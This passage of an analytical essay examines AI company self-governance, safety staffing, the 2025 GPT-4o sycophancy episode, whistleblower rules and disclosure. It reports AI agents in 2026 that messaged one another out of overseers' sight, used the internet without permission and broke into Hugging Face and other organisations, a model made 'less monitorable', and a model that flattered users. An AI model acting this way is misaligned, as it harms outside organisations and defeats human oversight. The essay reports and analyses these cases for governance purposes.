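The strict version of the argument still goes too far. Hermle and Leicht themselves accept that safe and reliable AI is often the best product to sell, and investors may accept a delay that protects the company's future. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for the sake of its mission. Investors probably limit how long and how often a company can wait, and no outsider knows the limit until the company reaches it.

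Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies face great pressure to reach the market before their competitors, raise billions of dollars and attract scarce talent (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024). Because of this pressure, and because nobody has established how much testing is enough, she said, the launch date at some companies determines how much safety work "can be crammed in beforehand".

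Both parts of Toner's explanation matter. If there were an agreed standard for a safe model, a manager who launched too early would at least know that the model had failed to meet it. Without one, the launch date is the only firm number in the discussion, and staff who want another month have to use an uncertain risk to justify a definite loss of sales.

Toner did not name the companies or launches she had in mind, so her testimony can't show how common the problem is. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, told the same hearing that the incentives to put rapid release first "apply to the entire industry", according to TechTarget. Both he and Toner had left OpenAI on bad terms with its leadership or out of disappointment with the company, which is a reason for some caution, but they had also seen its decisions from the inside.

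Toner told the senators that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She and Tasha McCauley, another former board member, had drawn the same lesson four months earlier in The Economist. In *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that self-governance could not be relied on to withstand the profit motive, and called on governments to build effective regulation. OpenAI's founders had designed an unusual structure to put its mission first, but Toner and McCauley thought even that had not been enough. Two members of the board that replaced theirs rejected their account of events at the company. The general argument about incentives doesn't depend on who was right, but OpenAI is a much weaker example if Toner and McCauley were wrong.

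### Compliance that outsiders can see

If companies have these incentives, customers and regulators might hope to correct them by insisting on documents and test results. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this approach goes wrong. In the model, an AI company chooses how open its system will be to inspection, for example by providing documentation and access for auditors, and separately chooses how much work to put into reducing harm. A business decides whether to buy the system and then how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalise the company for harm only if somebody has produced evidence.

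Burnat and Davidson assume that the buyer will adopt any system that meets a fixed standard of openness, and that greater openness makes it easier to collect evidence against the company. They also assume that switching to another supplier has a cost once the buyer has built its work around the system. The higher that cost, the less the buyer can do with evidence of a problem, so it spends less on looking for any.

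Under these assumptions, the company meets the checklist exactly and stops there, because being more open would not increase sales and would expose it to more penalties. It puts effort into reducing harm only as far as the expected penalties justify, and those are small when nobody is looking closely. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", meaning that the company satisfies the visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

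In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing, and removing the risk entirely would be best for society. When switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, the company reduces the chance of harm to 37%. When switching becomes much cheaper, the chance falls to 27%, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The company meets the same standard of openness in all three cases, so checking only that standard would not reveal whether the risk was 37% or zero.

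In the model, a stricter checklist leads the company to reduce harm further because it makes evidence easier to find, so paperwork doesn't crowd out safety work. But people who see good paperwork may assume that the harm reduction is equally good. An AI company's customers could make the same mistake if they checked that an AI model had a system card but didn't ask what the tests had left out.

Burnat and Davidson's figures are illustrative and were not fitted to data. Their model has one company and a single round of decisions, so it leaves out competitors and reputation, and everyone in it knows how large the risk is. The most debatable assumption is that the buyer can see how much the company has done to reduce harm but ignores this when deciding whether to buy. That rules out the reward for safety that supporters of self-governance rely on. But the model may be too optimistic about the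 most severe risks. Its buyer monitors the AI system because the buyer would suffer some of the harm, whereas a business that uses AI to write software has little reason to investigate whether the same system could help a stranger build a weapon.

### The case for self-governance

There is a serious case for leaving these decisions to companies. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better suited than governments to solving the collective problems of AI and had the right incentives to do so. She said people usually look to states because states have political legitimacy, can pass laws and exist partly to provide public goods, but she thought states were ill-equipped for this task. Some people in the industry still hold a similar view. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that in September 2026 some technology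 leaders were "bristling" at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Supporters first argue that a company knows its own model better than outsiders do, and companies often add that the science is too young for outsiders to write good rules. The company's knowledge is a strong reason to involve its engineers in estimating a risk. But a better estimate doesn't change who would be harmed. The company in the invented example knew the exact probability of disaster and launched anyway, because most of the harm would fall on others. As Toner told the senators, the immaturity of the science also counts against the companies, because it has not stopped them from building more capable systems. Companies can also share their knowledge with outsiders. The evaluators Amodei proposes would have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with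 some.

Companies can also act faster than legislators. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and added that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved." In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and it had started by November, when Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of possible legislation. OpenAI stopped its own training runs after its agents escaped, and a government that began drafting a law that day could hardly have stopped them as quickly. This speed is a great advantage when a company already wants to act, but a company has no reason to use it when a delay would cost it $200 million and save it $50 million. Companies can also drop precautions as quickly as they adopt them.

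Another argument is that accidents are bad for business. Customers leave an unreliable supplier, and talented staff may leave a reckless employer. The newsletter on the July statement argues that AI companies invest far too little in safety even from a selfish point of view, and that investing more would increase their sales. If so, the market makes the company bear more of the harm. In the invented example, the company would have to bear 40%, or $40 billion of a $100 billion disaster. A company worth several hundred billion dollars could plausibly lose that much of its value after a disaster that everyone traced to its model.

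Reputation becomes a weaker check as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In a $10 trillion catastrophe, a company worth $500 billion could bear at most 5% of the harm, even if the disaster destroyed it. Reputation should therefore work best against common, visible failures, such as a model that gives customers false answers, and worst against the rare catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. It also fails if nobody can discover whose model an attacker used, or if customers find it too expensive to switch. Competition for staff can encourage or discourage caution. Amodei reports that some candidates choose an employer for its responsible practices, but Toner told the senators that companies attract the best people only if they seem "the hottest place to do cutting-edge work".

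The most ambitious claim is that one careful company can raise standards everywhere. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which customers, journalists and job candidates press Anthropic's competitors to match its responsible practices. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. If he is right, competition is a much smaller problem. In the invented example, a rival that copied the delay would raise the saving from $167 million back to $500 million.

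Some evidence supports him. By 16 September, four days after his essay appeared, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, as Huamani reported. But admitting evaluators, unlike a delay, costs a company no sales. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, yet the proposals their leaders put forward in September depended on collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. Anthropic's pause in November is a better test of the race to the top, since copying it would cost a rival money.

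## When do safety staff enter the making of a product?

A company that wants to be careful can still consult its safety staff too late for them to achieve much. They can argue for a different product while it is only an idea, but a week before launch their options are to add a filter, ask for a delay or object. Changes are also more expensive by then, because the company has already paid for the training, promised customers a date and given its engineers their next project.

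### What they can still change

Imagine that a company wants to build a chatbot companion that remembers its users and talks to them every day.

| Stage | What safety staff can still change | What has become hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Whether to build it, whether children may use it, how much it remembers, how the company will judge its success | Very little |
| Training | Which answers earn the model a reward, which data it learns from, what it learns to refuse | The purpose of the product and its intended customers |
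| Testing | Which dangers to look for, what result would stop the launch | The model's habits, unless the company pays for more training |
| Launch | Filters, age limits, warnings, a smaller first release, the date | Almost everything about the model itself |
| Monitoring | The model's standing instructions, whether to withdraw it, the tests for the next version | Harm that users have already suffered |

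If a company decides at the outset to judge its AI companion by how many minutes people spend talking to it, engineers will train it to keep people talking. A filter added at launch then has to counteract that training in every conversation. A safety researcher at the first planning meeting could have proposed a different measure, when switching would have taken almost no work.

Early involvement also has a weakness, because at the planning stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, and some problems appear only when millions of people use it. Safety staff therefore have the most influence before much evidence is available. To use both that early influence and the later evidence, they have to be present at the start and still have some power at the end.

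AI systems can also now do harm before launch. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 did so during a test, so a safety team that reviewed only launches would have had no part in deciding how to contain them. A company can also intervene before launch, as OpenAI did when it paused its training after the attack.

### What researchers have found in industry

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Of the studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 people on average), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined several methods.

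The review, published in August 2026, describes some improvement. In the early studies, this work depended on individual enthusiasts. Some developers discovered biases in their models by accident, and some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for problems. In studies from 2024 and 2025, many teams examined their training data and considered who might be harmed while they were still defining the problem the model should solve. Companies had also created specialist jobs, and a few judged employees' performance partly on good documentation.

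But late involvement is still common enough that Deng and colleagues single it out as a type of failure. Responsible-AI staff often have to work within product teams' timetables and budgets, which leave them time for only superficial checks. Most available tools examine a finished model's answers, and few help with earlier choices such as which data to use. Companies that consult users tend to do so after settling the main features.

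Staff also lack authority. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. In several studies, leaders resisted precautions that would cost money or delay a launch. Managers often preferred to hire people to build products. Some companies have set up review boards, but these are rare and often lack clear power to change decisions. Employees told researchers that they were exhausted, or that colleagues had left for work with better support.

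Employees who wanted more support from their leaders could point to regulation, customer demand for safer products, or the company's reputation. Some employees worried that arguments about profit led only to superficial compliance.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies have it. Most of the evidence comes from people who do this work, and they may think it deserves more money, as people in most jobs do. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so this literature can't show how much safer a product becomes when safety staff join earlier. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

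More than 120 papers also reported that people responsible for this work often lacked the training to do it well. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair to women by deleting the data on people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details. Involving such staff from the start would not have helped much.

### Testers' unease and good numbers

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a launch decision that went wrong. On 24 April 2025, it began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

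OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

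The update then went through the company's usual checks. It did well in most of the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot. But nobody had turned this work into a test that a model had to pass before launch.

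Some of the expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers, so they were not necessarily safety staff. The company chose the favourable numbers over their impression and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial's numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn those ratings, so the model was likely to do well. The testers' impression was vague, but it did not come from the ratings.

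OpenAI could have caught the problem more easily during training. If one of the researchers who studied emotional reliance had reviewed the plan to reward thumbs-up ratings, they could have asked for a sycophancy test then. By launch week, the company could only trust the testers or overrule them.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the model was in use. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

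Supporters of self-governance can fairly cite this episode, because OpenAI found its mistake within days, reversed it and published an explanation that embarrassed it. OpenAI argues that real use helps it find subtle problems that tests miss. That argument is sound when a company can undo the damage, but it is much weaker for the dangers that safety frameworks cover, because a company that withdraws a model cannot take back what a terrorist has already learned from it. OpenAI is also the only source for this account, which leaves out how many testers were uneasy and who made the decision.

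How long testing lasts matters as much as when it starts. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When a journalist asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. Computers can run thousands of automated tests overnight, so a shorter period need not mean fewer tests, but human experts cannot work much faster than before. A few days may also be enough to find a serious problem but not to retrain the model.

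### When the reviewers approve

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved rules that let the company's chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, according to an internal document whose contents Reuters revealed in August 2025 (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots.

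Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and it removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta declined to provide the revised document.

These reviewers were involved early, approving rules for building and training the chatbots at the stage when safety staff are supposed to have the most influence. If Meta is right that the passages were a mistake, several departments missed it in a document they had formally approved. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, or each department checked only the parts that concerned it. Alternatively, some reviewers may have seen the passages and accepted them. Outsiders cannot tell which happened,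 but early review did not prevent the problem in either case.

In January 2026, a court filing in a lawsuit against Meta made internal messages public. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company over sexual material and propositions that children received on Facebook and Instagram. According to Reuters, the messages indicated that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

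Some of the objections came early. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it was defensible to let adults create romantic characters who were under 18. Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, also wanted to block this, according to The Western Journal, a conservative outlet relaying The Guardian's report. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that, in another exchange, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted.

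Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The state did choose which documents to file, and it was trying to win a case. According to the same documents, Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations between chatbots and minors. But the objections are dated and attributed to named people, and Meta's reply, as reported, did not dispute that staff had made them.

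Reuters had already reported in 2025 that Zuckerberg scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment, according to Common Dreams. If the report is accurate, everyone who worked on the product knew what the chief executive wanted. To object, a reviewer in that position needs unusual courage or a manager who isn't responsible for the product's success.

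### Computing power and standing

Safety researchers need chips as well as a place in product meetings, because without chips they can only comment on what other people have built. To find out whether a different way of training makes a model safer, they have to train models, which takes the same scarce chips that product teams want.

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Fortune relied on unnamed people who knew the team's work, and the team's exact share doesn't seem to be public.

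The wording of the promise made it hard to check. OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had in July 2023, so the amount would shrink relative to the company's growing total. The promise also ran for four years, which meant OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power would come later. It dissolved the team after ten months. *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (The National, 2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and called for a change of culture at the company.

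That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had left OpenAI, said that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's (2024) request for comment. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not see what happened among the company's leaders, so his remark is better evidence of how safety staff felt than of what management intended.

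OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work several times. Later in 2024 it broke up a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and gave the members other roles, and the team's leader became "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). He had left the company by August.

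OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes a single executive in charge of both.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about what happened next to the Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. In August, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents escaped from their test. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

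The outlets that had repeated the story reacted differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologizes for the original article and says the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added OpenAI's denial but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and that both sides agreed that in practice different senior people are responsible for different risks.

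That arrangement matters more than whether OpenAI still has a team with that name. A specialist in cyberattacks will probably judge a hacking tool better than a generalist would, but some dangers involve more than one specialty. When an AI agent hacks its way out of a test, the cybersecurity specialist might treat it as a question of hacking skill, while the specialist in self-improving AI might treat it as a question of control. Somebody has to combine the two views, and according to OpenAI's description, that is Jain's job.

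OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring by saying that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Deng and colleagues recommend something similar because they found that the work lasts longer when a company builds it into its normal development process.

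But after each reorganisation, staff also have to learn whom to warn, and a new manager may not know what the old one promised. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, so the number of changes proves little by itself. A better sign of safety staff's standing would be whether they kept their computing power and their ability to delay a launch after each change, but OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell. Much of this evidence concerns OpenAI because its former employees have talked to journalists so often. Other companies may have treated their safety staff better or worse.

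### Safety work between launches

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, an average of one every three and a half months. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

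Robinson blamed the company's culture and did not think another rule would solve the problem. OpenAI releases a product, then looks for problems and improves its safeguards, which it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and gave the example of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

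The GPT-4o update illustrates his argument well. OpenAI released a flawed model, noticed the flaw and repaired it, and the harm was probably limited for most users. A year later the company was again learning from a failure, but this one involved a break-in at other companies and did much more harm to people outside OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had recently delayed the release of a model over safety concerns and had also paused some of its training. These decisions show that its culture leaves some room for caution. Robinson could answer that they came after a serious failure, which is how he says OpenAI learns.

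Because he wrote launch reports, he saw every product when its deadline was closest, so the company may have looked more hurried to him than to researchers planning next year's models. But he also saw 12 launches in succession and could compare them, which few other employees could do.

### Inside the product team or outside it?

A company can place safety staff in its product teams or give them a department of their own. Staff in product teams hear about a plan while it can still change, and they know the model well enough to suggest an easy fix. They are also easier to ignore or win over. Their manager wants the product to launch and may decide their pay and promotion. After a year of work on a product, they probably want it to succeed too.

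Staff in a separate safety department can object at less personal risk, and they can notice when several products share a flaw. But they depend on product teams to share their plans. Engineers who expect the department to slow them down have a reason to tell it late. The later it hears, the more often it can only ask for a delay, which gives engineers more reason to see it as an obstacle.

The cases at OpenAI and Meta suggest that a company needs both safety staff who are involved early and independent reviewers who can stop a launch. With the GPT-4o update, a safety researcher close to the training could have asked for the missing test, and an independent reviewer could have acted on the testers' unease by stopping the launch. Early involvement was not enough at Meta, where staff had raised objections in January 2024 but, according to the court documents, the chief executive wanted something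 else.

One way to combine the two is to place safety staff in the product teams but have them report to a head of safety who is not responsible for the launch date. They would hear about plans early, and their promotions would not depend on the product. The head of safety would also need the power to stop a launch, or at least to require anyone who overrules a safety objection to do so in writing. This system is expensive because the company needs more specialists, and it would sometimes delay harmless products. A small company might not be able to afford it, and the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that start-ups already find it harder than large companies to make room for safety work.

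As OpenAI describes it, its Preparedness work partly resembles this arrangement, since specialists in each kind of risk report to a head of safety. But if Jain reports in turn to the executive who took charge of both research and safety in July, disputes between research and safety go to that executive, who can settle them quickly and may well choose caution. Safety staff would still be in a weaker position than if their head took disputes directly to the chief executive, because a manager with a research schedule to meet would decide which of their objections went further.

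## Who decides what information is shared?

A warning about an AI system can change a decision only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Staff depend on their managers to pass warnings on, while evaluators, governments and the public depend mostly on the company for information.

| Route | Who decides what to pass on | What they may hold back | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From staff to management | The employee who sees a problem, then each manager above | Anything that looks minor at the time | Colleagues who saw the same evidence |
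| From the company to evaluators and governments | Management, within its contracts and a few legal duties | Data outside the agreed scope, and incidents too small for the law to cover | An evaluator who asks for more, or a victim who traces the harm |
| From the company to the public | Management | Attack methods, trade secrets and, in practice, much else | Usually only staff and evaluators who have seen the original |

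### How news of the 2026 incidents got out

OpenAI told the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face one day after it worked out that the agents were responsible, but one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission eight weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
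| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test of hacking skills and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
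| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

The longest delay was inside OpenAI. One team saw agents communicating with one another in May, and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not realise it was happening in early July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel found that engineers understood the significance of the May traffic only after an audit in July. OpenAI's investigation that month established that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

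This looks more like misjudgement than concealment. The on-call staff were watching a test that asked agents to hack things, so strange network activity may have seemed normal. But OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and when.

OpenAI (2026) did not mention the warnings from May and June in its first announcement, perhaps because it had not yet connected them to the attack. It described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face had dealt with the intrusion long before then. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it by itself days before OpenAI made the connection.

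The known extent of the activity kept growing. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Outside researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. They suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off the agents' access. US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI in a letter of 9 September why it had not disclosed this (Blumenthal (2026)). If the researchers are right, OpenAI kept quiet about something it already knew, which is more serious than failing to understand an alert. Bot Mutiny has since reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar activity, and that it had notified a sixth Australian government website.

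Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the oldest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July, though it could reach only two of the three at first, and neither of those had noticed the access. It told the public on 30 July.

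The automated search also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had overlooked and found a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic had been unaware of it for about seven months and found it only because an outside evaluator was about to look at the records.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) says the public learned of these break-ins only because OpenAI and Anthropic decided to disclose them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have identified OpenAI without its help. Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents secret, at least for a while, but it published them within a week of finding them. That is a point in favour of self-governance, though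 outsiders can't know how many companies have found something similar and not disclosed it.

### Staff who want to raise the alarm

An employee quoted by Time, and later by Blumenthal, said that at OpenAI "related incidents have been happening for a while". Employees who think their managers are downplaying a danger may want to tell someone else, but OpenAI once made doing so very expensive for them.

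In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described safety staff as marginalised, refused to sign. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it released most former employees from the promise.

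The agreements may have silenced people even though OpenAI never took anyone's equity, because employees deciding whether to sign could not know that it wouldn't. The agreements also made it hard for outsiders to tell, before May 2024, whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they feared losing their equity.

The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, but accepted that companies should be able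 to protect their trade secrets.

In October 2026, a dispute arose over the line between a warning and a leak. OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was examining the attack at OpenAI's request. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

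The two sides disagree about the reasons for the dismissals, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations of its rules on handling information, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it.

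In an open letter on 8 October, the three fired researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

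Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. A company that lets in evaluators has to be able to act against an employee who gives them more than it agreed to share, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. But OpenAI's other employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator. If they can't work out what Korbak did wrong, their safest course is to tell METR as little as possible.

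California's *SB 53* has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns, if those staff have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, update the employee who made the report every month, and inform their officers and directors every quarter.

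These protections are narrow. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger by chance may not qualify. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A warning about a chatbot that flirts with children would therefore not be protected unless the company was also breaking this law. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Journalists and private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law would probably not protect someone who told METR more than the company allowed.

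Other laws fill some of the gaps, but they vary by state, and legislators wrote them with other industries in mind. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the result a patchwork and wants Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a joint letter from 22 groups as a sign of support for the bill and describes how restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from speaking up. The bill would protect AI workers who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If their employer retaliated, they could get their job back and twice their lost pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

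### What a company may fairly keep secret

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. If testers find a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, printing those questions in a system card would help people who want to grow one. Publishing unfixed software flaws can likewise help attackers. After its agents broke into software through one such flaw, OpenAI privately told the software's maker on 6 July so that it could fix the flaw before attackers found out. Anthropic at first published only one of its transcripts, partly redacted, because the others could have exposed the organisations its models had broken into.

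Companies also have real trade secrets. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival that read about it could copy it for much less. If publishing a safety test meant giving away a training method, companies would have a reason to run fewer tests.

Companies also keep some information secret only to protect their reputations. A company may not want customers to know that it ignored an alert, or that its testers had only four days to do their work. Publishing such facts would not help an attacker and would give rivals little they could use. These are also the facts outsiders most need to judge whether the company keeps its promises.

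SB 53 makes roughly this distinction. A developer may black out parts of the documents it has to publish in order to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But the developer applies these rules itself, and readers can't tell from the redacted document what the real reason was.

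Companies often have both kinds of reason for withholding the same sentence. Rivals would have liked to read Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, and the estimate also suggested that the company might be closer to one of its own thresholds than the public version implied. Readers learned about the difference only because METR had seen both versions.

A company can sometimes disclose the effect of a secret without revealing the secret. OpenAI built Astra with a new technique that safety researchers warned could make the model's reasoning harder to inspect. According to Blumenthal, when OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, it disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable". Users and legislators need to know this, and it does little to help rivals copy the technique. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar principle for records of important decisions. A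 company could withhold a record's contents for a stated reason and period, but it would always have to disclose that the record exists.

### What evaluators and governments get to see

A company can meet its legitimate needs for secrecy by showing sensitive material to a few vetted outsiders, who promise not to reveal it and publish their conclusions. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to fully separated within the organisation, so that even its own staff see only what they need (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). A trade secret or an attack method shared this way is nearly as safe as it was before. A company that still refuses may doubt the evaluator's security, for example, or worry about what the evaluator will conclude.

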